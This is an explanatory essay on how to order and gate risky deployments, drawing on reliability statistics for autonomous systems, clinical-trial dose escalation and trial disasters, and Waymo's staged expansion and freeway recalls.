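Some night trips would help much more than extra campus trips. If the robots first made 4,000 night trips without an accident, the planned 20,000 would be five times the night record, and the planned 80,000 campus trips would be four times the campus record. The worst-case risk would return to about 6%, because the kind of trip the company has sampled least relative to its plans limits the horizon. A company therefore has another reason to sample a hard setting early and on a small scale, even if it expects to find no faults there. The company would still have all its original doubt about junctions when the 4,000 trips began, so it would want an employee beside each robot. It could count those trips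 as clean only if it could work out what the robot would have done alone.

### Carrying evidence into a new setting or version

A strict assessor could disregard the campus record whenever anything changes. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is nearly that strict, accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that this wastes useful information, since small changes seldom make a system radically less reliable. But to use the old record, an assessor needs a separate argument that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

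Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong that argument has to be. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers there, and the company wants the same confidence in city B. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in B as in A, the car needs no miles in B. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million fatality-free miles there, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply if the car stays in one city and the company replaces version A of its software with version B.

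So a 1% doubt about whether the cities are comparable makes a difference of 19 million miles, and driving in city A can't remove that doubt. The company would have to compare the cities on factors such as road layout, weather and traffic. For a software update, it could look at how often similar updates have made earlier systems worse. Even if an update only fixes a fault, the old version's safety record doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

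The 170 million miles exceed the 69 million that city A needed from scratch because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the car would be extremely safe in A, but for B assumed only that it would probably be no worse than in A. If the engineers can justify confidence in the car's safety in B directly, they should include it. Salako and colleagues find that doing so noticeably strengthens the conclusion. They also find that weak arguments for similarity may add nothing. With 90% prior confidence in the car in each city, raising the confidence that it is no worse in B makes no difference until that confidence passes 90%.

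Their calculations also show that, beyond roughly 500 million clean runs in A, further clean runs there lower the assessor's confidence in B. A record that good makes it more likely that the system is almost perfect in A, and the assessor hasn't ruled out that it is almost perfect there but inadequate in B. The three authors expect readers to find this belief unreasonable, and suggest that an assessor who gets such a result should look for relevant knowledge that the calculation left out. The belief is more reasonable in the robot's case, because a spotless record on campus could mean either that the robot is excellent or that the campus never triggers its fault.

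Safe operation in a hard setting is better evidence of safety in an easy one than the reverse. Salako and colleagues give the example of a test that contains the same types of task as ordinary use, but more of the types on which the system is likely to fail. Suppose a robot fails on one in 1,000 trips across busy junctions and one in 100,000 other trips. If 5% of ordinary trips cross such a junction, the robot will fail about 6 times in 100,000 trips. If the company raises the share to 50% in a test, it will fail about 50 times. The company doesn't need to know either failure rate. As long as junction trips are the more dangerous type, a robot that does well in the test should do at least as well in ordinary use.

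This advantage of early contact with hard settings depends on two conditions. First, each type of trip must be the same in both places. A clean record in a crowded square with no roads is little evidence of safety at junctions, however difficult the square was. Second, the company must be right about which trips are hard. It may be right about known hardware limits, but for undiscovered software faults, past experience shows only which trips cause more failures on average, and the robot's actual fault may not follow that pattern.

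### Records that leave out what failed

The quality of the record matters as well as its length. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a software monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned movement. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. The paper compares assessors who know which of these errors occurred with those who know only how many there were.

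Assessors who know the type of each error and assessors who only count errors reach the same conclusion when there have been no errors. After a single error, their conclusions can differ enormously. In one case, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't. Under a weaker assumption about how rare each type of error can be, no number is enough for the assessor who knows the type. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two types of mistake, so seeing it even once is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. Counting all errors alike misses this evidence and makes a calculation meant to be cautious too optimistic. A robot company could make the same error if its gate for the next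 deployment counts "incidents" without separating needless stops from failures to stop.

Salako and Muhammad also drop the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. Easy conditions can persist, as they might on a campus in August. An assessor who allows for this grows more confident at first as the clean record lengthens, but eventually grows less confident, because even an unreliable system can have a very long clean run in easy conditions. They describe logs that would help an assessor check for this by recording details of each decision, such as the type of road, the weather, the speed and the software version. Their results hold only between major software updates or changes of environment, so a company would need the additional arguments about similarity each time it moved the system to a new environment.

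### Koopman's objection

In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He has the same objection to arguments that a vehicle is "probably perfect", which resemble the P in the calculations above, and to releasing updates in phases. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a summary of his slides, concludes that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is itself unsafe. The company may discover a dangerous fault only when the car hits someone.

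Koopman (2023) also rejects the claim that future safety improvements justify taking chances now, and calls for a "do no harm" approach to deployment. But Kalra and Groves, cited in slides by Strigini (2021), calculated that introducing cars early, when they prevent 10% of road deaths, would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they prevent 90%. Strigini notes that the public may still dislike this transfer of risk to them. The estimate applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and at an early gate a company doesn't know whether its cars are.

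Koopman's alternative is to base confidence on the safety case, which *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The robot company's case might include the claim that its robots recognise every red light. If a robot then crosses on red and nothing hits it, the company's record is still accident-free, but its safety case is no longer sound. The company should stop using the crossings until it has repaired the robot or found another way to make them safe, even though a count of accidents would give it no reason to stop.

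Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method doesn't rely on exposure alone either. If P is zero, the worst-case risk for the next stage is 100%, no matter how long the system has run safely. The company needs good reasons for confidence before the first trip, and a safety case is an obvious source of them.

They can also point out that safety cases are sometimes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly a safety assessment can fail. Suppose a safety case claims that an aircraft has a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per flight. An assessor is 99% sure that the claim is right, and believes that the chance is at most one in a thousand if it is wrong. The upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then

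0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

An assessor who is 99% confident in a claimed risk of one in a billion may still have to assume an overall risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the result unless the assessor also became more confident in the claim. Safe operation reduces the doubt, but slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a limit of one accident per 100,000 trips needs about 1,000 accident-free trips before the worst-case estimate of accident risk on the next trip falls to one in 10,000. In their 2024 slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend strict monitoring during this period, and backup arguments that make more modest claims with greater confidence.

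A safety case applies to a specific environment, so it doesn't avoid the problem of moving between settings. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the usual definition breaks down when the environment changes or nobody can fully define it. A robot company with an excellent safety case for its campus would still need a new argument for the night junctions.

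Both approaches therefore require a good argument before the first trip, and both leave some doubt that only operation can reduce. Koopman's objection is strongest where the company chooses P and strangers bear the consequences if P is too high. The formula gives the size of a risk, but whether the company may impose that risk is a separate question. A 6% chance of at least one accident in 100,000 trips might be acceptable if the likely accident is a bruised ankle on a footpath. If the likely accident is a bus crash, the company should need a much stronger case, which a clean record on campus can't provide, before it sends robots across the junction unsupervised.

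## How do clinical trials decide who is exposed first?

In drug development, written rules cover most of the choices described so far. A setting in a drug trial is a group of people taking a drug at a given dose and degree of supervision. The table shows the usual sequence of trial phases, and its numbers of people come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s public guide to drug development.

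| Phase | Main question | Who takes the drug | Number of people | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What doses can people tolerate? | Healthy volunteers, or patients if the drug is very toxic | 20 to 100 | Constant, often in a hospital unit |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | Carefully selected patients with the disease | Up to several hundred | Frequent clinic visits |
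| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | A wider range of patients | 300 to 3,000 | Scheduled visits at many sites |
| 4 | What rare or late harms appear after approval? | Patients in ordinary care | Several thousand | Ordinary care, with doctors reporting problems |

At each later stage in the table, more people take the drug, they differ more from one another, and doctors watch each of them less closely. A reaction that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once among 100 people taking the drug in phase 1, but a 95% chance among 3,000 in phase 3.

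### Doses and people

Trials vary both the dose and the people who take it, in separate sequences. In a typical first trial, all the participants are healthy adults and only the dose changes. Small groups, called cohorts, take increasingly large single doses, and later cohorts take repeated doses. Once the company has settled on a dose, it keeps that dose roughly constant and moves on to patients with the disease, then to older or sicker patients.

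A dose that healthy adults tolerate may be too high for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers first trials in humans, therefore advises developers who foresee such differences to consider going back to single, escalating doses in the first patient cohort. A robot company that followed the same advice after running 1,000 trips a day on campus would start with perhaps ten a day in the city.

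The guideline also bars a company from dosing the next cohort until it has treated the current one and reviewed the results. Reviewers also recheck all the earlier cohorts, because a harm may appear a week after a dose when the decision to escalate needed only 48 hours of data. The protocol, the trial's written plan, can allow reviewers to take longer than planned, but a company must apply for a formal amendment to shorten the review. When reviewers check whether the trial has reached its exposure limit, they use the highest drug level in any one participant's body, not the average.

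### How doctors raise the dose in cancer trials

The traditional rule for raising the dose of a cancer drug is called 3+3. Before the trial, doctors list the doses they may try and decide which side effects are severe enough to count against a dose. These are called dose-limiting toxicities. The doctors then treat three patients at the lowest dose.

- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the doctors move up to the next dose.
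- If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose. They move up if none of the new patients has one, and stop otherwise.
- If two or three do, they stop.

The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a dose-limiting toxicity. If a dose stops the trial and only three patients have received the next lower dose, the doctors treat three more at that lower dose to check that it meets this limit.

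Suppose a dose causes severe toxicity in a proportion p of patients. The doctors move past it if the first three patients are all unharmed, or if exactly one is harmed and the next three are not:

chance of moving up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²(1 − p)³

If p is 0.1, the chance that the dose passes is 0.729 + 0.177, or about 91%. If p is 0.3, the chance is 0.343 + 0.151, or about 49%, so a dose that severely harms 30% of patients passes about half the time.

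The errors add up over a whole trial. Suppose five doses cause severe toxicity in 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of patients. The doctors have about a 37% chance of stopping before they try the dose with 30% toxicity, and about a 31% chance of treating patients at the dose with 50% toxicity. Stopping too soon also does harm, because the company may develop the drug at a dose too low to help people dying of cancer.

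These errors occur partly because 3+3 doesn't use results from other doses. In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses all the results so far. Doctors choose a target, such as severe toxicity in 30% of patients, and a statistical model of how toxicity rises with dose. After each patient or small cohort, they update the model and give the next patient the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. Most versions don't let them skip an untested dose when raising the dose.

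As a simplified example, suppose the doctors think a drug is equally likely to be mild or harsh. If it is mild, it causes severe toxicity in 10% of patients at the middle dose and 25% at the high dose. If it is harsh, the figures are 30% and 50%. They treat three patients at the middle dose. If none has severe toxicity, the probability that the drug is harsh falls to 32%, and the estimated toxicity of the high dose is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 25%, or 33%. That is close to the target, so the next patients get the high dose. If one of the three has severe toxicity, the probability that the drug is harsh rises to 64%. The estimated toxicity is then 41% at the high dose and 23% at the middle dose, so the trial stays at the middle dose.

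In simulations the method usually finds the right dose more often than 3+3 does, but it needs a statistician and a reasonable model, whereas doctors can apply 3+3 without a computer. It also relies on toxicity normally rising with dose, so that results at one dose help predict toxicity at the next. A robot company can't place its settings on a single scale like this, because settings such as a campus and a crowded square differ in kind.

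Both methods look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. This made sense for chemotherapy, because a larger dose usually killed more of the tumour. But many newer cancer drugs block one molecule, and once a drug has blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose may add only side effects. The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses. Its August 2024 guidance recommends that companies compare several doses, preferably in a randomised trial, before applying for approval. When the FDA approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib in 2021 at 960 mg a day, it required the manufacturer, Amgen, to test 240 mg as well.

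### Healthy people or sick people first?

Drug trials often start with healthy adults, who can't benefit from the drug, because harm is easier to detect in them. If a heart patient who takes four other medicines faints after the first dose, doctors can't easily tell whether the new drug, an old one or the disease was responsible. A healthy adult also has a better chance of recovering from a bad reaction. The European Medicines Agency's list of factors to consider when choosing between healthy volunteers and patients includes patients' greater variability, their other medicines, and whether the expected toxicities are acceptable in healthy people.

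Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit, so the guideline allows much less harm to them. Under the guideline, it is inappropriate to deliberately search for their maximum tolerated dose. Dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same cohort. If a dose caused serious reactions in 10% of people, a cohort of six would have no serious reactions only 53% of the time. By comparison, a dose that caused severe toxicity in 10% of people would pass the 3+3 rule 91% of the time. The two rules don't cover exactly the same reactions, but the rule for healthy volunteers is still stricter.

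Trials of traditional chemotherapy start with patients because many of these drugs damage DNA, and a healthy volunteer would risk cancer without any medical benefit. The first participants are usually people with advanced cancer who have run out of standard treatments. They might benefit, though the chance is often small. Chihara and colleagues (2022) reviewed phase 1 trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute and found that tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 9.6% of patients between 2000 and 2005, and in 18% between 2013 and 2019. Over the whole period, treatment killed about 0.7% of patients. Some participants expect much more benefit than this, so their consent protects them less than it appears to.

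Clinical trials usually test drugs in adults before children. A young child can't consent, and US rules generally allow researchers to expose children to substantial risk only if the child might benefit directly, which rules out most first trials in healthy children. But a drug's safety in adults doesn't guarantee that it's safe for children. In the 1950s, doctors gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to newborn babies, and some died because their livers couldn't yet break the drug down.

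### Two trials that went wrong

On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel ran the first human trial of the antibody TGN1412 for its German developer, TeGenero, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that the antibody activates T cells, a type of immune cell, without the second signal they normally require. Six healthy men received it and two received a placebo, with infusions starting about ten minutes apart. The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys.

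Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006), who treated the six men, reported that all of them had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of their infusions. Over the following hours, their lungs and kidneys began to fail and their blood pressure collapsed, according to *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19*. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land?* notes that some had permanent injuries.

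The starting dose in the London trial was too high. The review *TGN1412* suggests that a subtle difference between the monkey and human versions of the antibody's target made the drug far more potent in people. A large safety margin based on monkey data therefore gave little protection. The European Medicines Agency now also asks developers to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans. It asks them to start healthy volunteers below the dose at which the drug is expected to work, unless they can justify a higher one. When researchers later gave volunteers the same antibody, they began at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the London dose. Tabares and colleagues (2014) reported no repeat of the reaction.

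The timing was a separate mistake. A reaction that takes about an hour to appear will be noticed too late if the next infusion starts after ten minutes. If Parexel had waited two hours after dosing the first man, the other five would probably have avoided harm.

In sentinel dosing, one participant receives the drug before the rest of the cohort. In a placebo-controlled trial, another may receive the placebo at the same time. Staff then watch them for a set period and review the results before dosing anyone else. Under the European guideline, developers should use sentinel dosing for every cohort, whether its members take one dose or several, unless they can give a scientific reason not to.

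Sentinel dosing works best against common harms. If a drug injures everyone who takes it, using a sentinel cuts injuries in a cohort of six from six to one. If it injures 10% of people, the expected number falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, because the sentinel will probably be fine and the other five will then take the drug. The waiting period also has to be long enough for harm to appear, as a trial in France showed ten years later.

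The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocked an enzyme involved in pain signalling. The research company Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes. Earlier cohorts had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, or 20 mg a day for ten days, without serious harm. On 6 January 2016 six volunteers in the next cohort began taking 50 mg a day, while two took a placebo. One of the six fell ill on 10 January, after his fifth dose, and went to hospital that evening. Biotrial gave the others their sixth dose the next morning before stopping the trial. The first man to fall ill died on 17 January, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms, some of them severe.

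Neither a large single dose nor a longer course of smaller doses had revealed the danger. By the fifth day, the six men had each taken 250 mg, compared with 200 mg each over ten days in the previous cohort. A sentinel watched for 24 hours would have seemed healthy, so Biotrial would have had to start one volunteer at least five days before the others to protect them.

Researchers also had little to learn from such a high dose. An expert committee convened by the French medicines regulator concluded that 50 mg was roughly 10 to 40 times the dose probably needed to block the enzyme completely. French government inspectors criticised Biotrial for not telling the other volunteers about the man in hospital before they took another dose.

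The European Medicines Agency then revised its guideline to take account of the Rennes trial, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design*. Under the revised version, developers setting the maximum dose should consider the point at which a drug has fully blocked its target and a higher dose can do no more good. They must also tell investigators and participants about serious safety problems before the next planned dose.

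### Elevidys and the boys who could no longer walk

A later disaster came from giving a treatment to a different group of patients. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that destroys muscle and mostly affects boys. Symptoms often begin between the ages of three and six, so researchers had a reason to treat young children without waiting years for results in adults. Elevidys, from the US company Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened version of the missing muscle protein. Patients receive it in a single infusion, and it cannot be removed afterward.

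On 22 June 2023 the FDA approved Elevidys for children aged four and five who could still walk, according to the original indication on its *ELEVIDYS* page. This was an accelerated approval, based on a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of the shortened protein in the children's muscles. The FDA acknowledged that nobody had yet established that the treatment improved movement.

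On 20 June 2024 the FDA extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who couldn't walk. The Muscular Dystrophy Association (2024) reported that the approval was traditional for patients who could walk and accelerated for those who couldn't. A later FDA press release dates the approval for patients who couldn't walk to June 2023, which contradicts the original indication.

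Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, made the decision despite disagreeing with his reviewers about the evidence that the drug worked. He explained his reasons in *Center Director Decisional Memo*. In a randomised trial of 125 boys aged four to seven, the drug had missed its main target, a score for overall movement. But treated boys improved more than the placebo group at getting up from the floor, walking or running ten metres, and climbing stairs. The company had treated only eight patients who couldn't walk. Marks argued that the drug worked by the same mechanism in them, had raised their levels of the protein and might slow an irreversible decline for which they had few other treatments. He acknowledged that the safety data for this group were limited.

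Six of the eight patients were in a single cohort that had no serious adverse events, which is very limited evidence of safety. A group of six would have a 5% chance of no serious adverse events even if the drug seriously harmed 39% of such patients, and a 94% chance if it seriously harmed 1% of them.

The patients who couldn't walk also tended to be older and heavier, and doctors set the dose by weight. In the randomised trial, the boys weighed 21.8 kg on average, and the heaviest was 41.6 kg. At the same dose per kilogram, a 70 kg boy would receive more than three times as much virus as the average boy in that trial. So extending treatment to the new population also increased the total dose, even though the dose on the label looked unchanged.

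In 2025 two boys who couldn't walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Reuters reported that one was 16 and weighed 70 kg, and the other was 15 and weighed 50 kg. Both were heavier than anyone in the randomised trial, but two deaths are too few to tell whether weight, age or the advanced disease mattered most. Marks had recorded one serious liver injury among the 63 boys who received the drug in that trial. The label already warned of serious liver injury, but not of liver failure or death, according to FDA (2025).

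On 15 June 2025, after the second death, Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who couldn't walk, according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. On 18 July the FDA announced a third death from liver failure. The patient, a man with another form of muscular dystrophy, had received a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus as Elevidys. The agency asked Sarepta that day to stop all Elevidys shipments. The company refused at first, then agreed to pause them from 22 July.

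The pause for patients who could walk lasted about a week. Shipments to them resumed after investigators found that the drug had not caused the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* described the sudden reversal as puzzling because the FDA's statement didn't explain how the agency had weighed the three earlier deaths. But all three of those patients had been unable to walk, so the agency had some reason to treat the two groups differently.

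On 14 November 2025 the FDA limited the approved use to patients who can walk. It also added its most prominent type of warning, about liver failure, and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year after treatment.

Marks had a serious argument for extending the approval in 2024. A boy who loses the use of his arms while waiting for a trial to finish won't get it back. A randomised trial in patients who couldn't walk was already under way, but the approval let other such patients receive the drug outside it. Restricting them to the trial would have limited how many people received an irreversible treatment before doctors knew how dangerous it was for them. It would not have removed the danger, since the FDA's reports of the two deaths came from both trial and ordinary use.

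Sarepta is now running a smaller stage of this kind. It is giving Elevidys and sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to about 25 patients who can't walk, to see whether adding sirolimus reduces liver injury (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2026). Sarepta (2026) expects to finish enrolling patients by the end of 2026 and to have 12-week results in early 2027. Even if none of the 25 suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

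### What doesn't carry over to AI

A drug trial tests a fixed product. The European Medicines Agency expects the material used in the main laboratory and animal studies to represent what people will receive, and a company that changes its manufacturing process has to show that the old results still apply. If a trial reveals a toxic effect, the company can lower the dose, exclude some patients or abandon the drug, but it can't repair the molecule and continue. An AI developer can repair its system, which is a great advantage, but the old version's safety record may not apply to the repaired one.

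Trial participants, or their parents, also agree to take part after hearing about the risks, and most harm from a drug falls on the person who took it. The passengers on the bus in Tallinn had not given such consent. An AI system that sends messages or changes records can also harm people who don't know it exists. A developer can ask its first users for consent but can't ask everyone those users deal with.

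The number of people at risk in an early trial is fixed in advance, and the staff know who they are. In Rennes, someone had to hand each volunteer his sixth dose, so a phone call that morning could have prevented the dosing. An AI agent that runs unattended can continue without anyone taking such a step, so its developer has to build in a limit on how much it can do before somebody checks the results.

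## How have robotaxi operators ordered roads, weather and cities?

A robotaxi company can decide in advance which roads, speeds, weather and times to design its cars to drive in. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain. If a requested trip would go outside the domain, the car should find another route or decline. If thick fog arrives halfway through a trip, the car should stop somewhere safe.

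Companies expand by enlarging this domain, which they can do one dimension at a time. In June 2022 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, except in heavy rain, fog or smoke. Cruise could then expand by adding streets or daylight hours, driving faster, or operating in worse weather.

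Operators often expand their service areas a few neighbourhoods at a time. In October 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, extended its Los Angeles service to Torrance and its San Diego service to La Jolla, according to Waymo (2026). Operators usually add airports separately. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that Waymo had a permit for San Francisco's airport but had to complete phased testing before it could sell rides there.

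Companies also choose who rides first, often starting with employees and then admitting people from a waiting list. Employees can give more useful reports. The choice of riders affects who is in the car when something goes wrong, but it doesn't change the risk to people outside the car, such as cyclists.

### What California's permits put in order

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, with separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. Its pilot programmes cover free rides, with or without a driver, and its deployment programmes allow fares.

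These permits control how a company removes the human driver, but they don't require it to start in an easy place. Cruise, for example, started in San Francisco under these permits. Waymo launched its service in Arizona, where the state required much less of operators, so it may have chosen Phoenix as much for the rules as for the wide, dry roads.

A company may also wait long after a regulator approves an expansion. The commission approved Waymo's cars for freeways in March 2024, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, but the public couldn't ride in them there for another 20 months. For most of that time, Waymo's own requirements were stricter than the state's.

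Permits don't always separate changes, either. In January 2026 Waymo asked the commission to approve a new passenger safety plan because the DMV had approved both a larger territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai (Waymo, *Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026).

### Waymo's route out of the suburbs

Waymo invited residents of metropolitan Phoenix to join its first public trial in 2017 and launched a commercial service there in 2018, according to Waymo's timeline. In late 2020 it opened a driverless service around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. The Robot Report described this approach as focusing first on "friendly driving environments".

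Waymo relied heavily on supervised driving before that launch. In 2019 its cars drove about 6 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator at the wheel. From 2019 to September 2020, they drove only 65,000 miles without one. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. It counted 47 contacts in total, including both real and simulated ones. The delivery robot company would need to do a similar analysis before it could count its supervised night trips as incident-free.

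Waymo took its driverless service to San Francisco next, having tested around the Bay Area since 2009 (Waymo, *Expanding our testing in San Francisco*, 2021). In 2021 its cars drove more than 2.7 million miles in the city in increasingly difficult conditions, including day and night driving, varied weather, dense traffic on Masonic Avenue, and pedestrians and road closures on Valencia Street on a Saturday night (Waymo, 2022). Waymo began offering paid driverless rides to the public there in August 2023 and in Los Angeles in 2024. It therefore started its driverless service in suburbs, but had tested supervised cars on difficult streets long before running driverless ones there.

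Freeways came later still, although avoiding them made trips slow. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla took the interstate and finished a 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo car kept to local roads and took nearly 55.

In January 2024 Waymo began driverless freeway rides in Phoenix for employees only. Its cars and trucks had already driven millions of freeway miles with a specialist on board, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). On 12 November 2025 it opened freeway trips to some members of the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It began serving San José's airport the same day, and initially limited service in San José to the city centre and a few nearby areas.

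Waymo repeated much of this order in the cities where it launched in 2026. In Dallas, it began service in February with riders from an interest list. After nearly 150,000 of them had taken rides, Waymo opened the service to everyone and said it would soon begin driverless testing on the city's freeways (Waymo, 2026).

### Why freeways teach slowly

Engineers used to expect freeways to be easy. Freeways have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins explains in a quote in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup, according to *Waymo is hitting the highway*.

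Speed is part of the reason. A car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and less time to react. Waymo's engineers say its sensors can detect objects up to three football fields (about 275 metres) away. A car covers that distance in about 9 seconds at 65 miles per hour and about 25 seconds at 25.

Pierre Kreitmann, a principal software engineer at Waymo, has pointed out that critical events are rarer on freeways. A car can go a long way without encountering anything that tests it, so the company learns little from each mile. If such events are 20 times rarer per mile on a freeway than in a city, a freeway car that covers four times as many miles per hour will still encounter them only a fifth as often per hour.

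The freeway is therefore like the hospital corridor in the delivery robot example, where driving was easy but a failure could be serious. Under the rule of lowest harm per detection, it belongs late in the order, at least for faults that city streets would also reveal. City driving can also injure people, as it did in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

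But a company that learns slowly on freeways may face years of further testing if it finishes every city stage before it starts driving on them. Waymo avoided some of this delay by running supervised freeway tests alongside its city service.

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* explains that Waymo also created rare events itself, using closed courses and simulations to collect examples of crashes, system failures and difficult manoeuvres. At the November 2025 launch, Waymo showed reporters videos from its freeway tests, which included skidding vehicles, flooding and animals running across the road. Kreitmann told them the company had "made sure the Waymo driver can handle them all", according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025).

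### What the late settings revealed

Waymo ran its freeway service for about six months, then paused it nationwide after several cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by a passenger who wrote that his car had gone through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Its federal report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

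More than a year of staff rides hadn't prevented this, perhaps because the programme was too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car mishandles a closure once in 50,000 freeway trips. If employees take 10,000 trips, there is an 82% chance that the fault never appears. Once the public takes 20,000 trips a week, the first failure should occur in two or three weeks.

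Opening freeways a few years earlier to the same small group might therefore have achieved little. A company that wants to find this fault early would do better to deliberately send supervised cars to roadworks, at night and in several cities, which would make the stage harder without adding many miles.

Waymo issued a separate recall of 3,800 cars over floodwater in May 2026, according to Planetizen. Six months earlier, it had included flooding among the hazards it showed reporters. The freeway tests may have involved a different kind of flood, but Kreitmann's assurance was too broad. Phoenix was also a poor place to learn about deep water because it gets about a ninth as much rain as Miami, which Waymo added later.

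*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, August 2026) linked a series of situations that Waymo's cars couldn't handle to the company's growth to 15 cities. The new cities and the larger fleet could each have contributed.

Waymo returned to freeways on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, after a software update. Riders had to join an interest list, and the company said it might reroute cars for reasons it knew about in advance, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The return was cautious, but its order had little to do with the fault, since every city has roadworks. Waymo could have tested the repair more directly by starting on stretches of freeway with no planned closures, then adding closures with a specialist on board.

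The repair wasn't enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. They involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so the newer system can't be the whole explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether the repair made the failures less frequent without knowing how many freeway trips the cars made before and after it.

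On 5 November three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the DMV. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The same day, Waymo issued another software update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins reports that three cars entered a closure a few days after this update, but the DMV dates its three-car incident to the day before the update. If these are the same event, it isn't evidence that the update failed.

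The DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways from 11 November. It called the operations an imminent hazard because cars kept entering places where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), although Potter counts 15 areas.

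This second pause was a partial rollback, because service continued on surface streets and specialists kept testing the cars on freeways. Pausing freeway service in Phoenix and Miami made sense even though California's order didn't apply there, because the cars in those cities could have the same fault.

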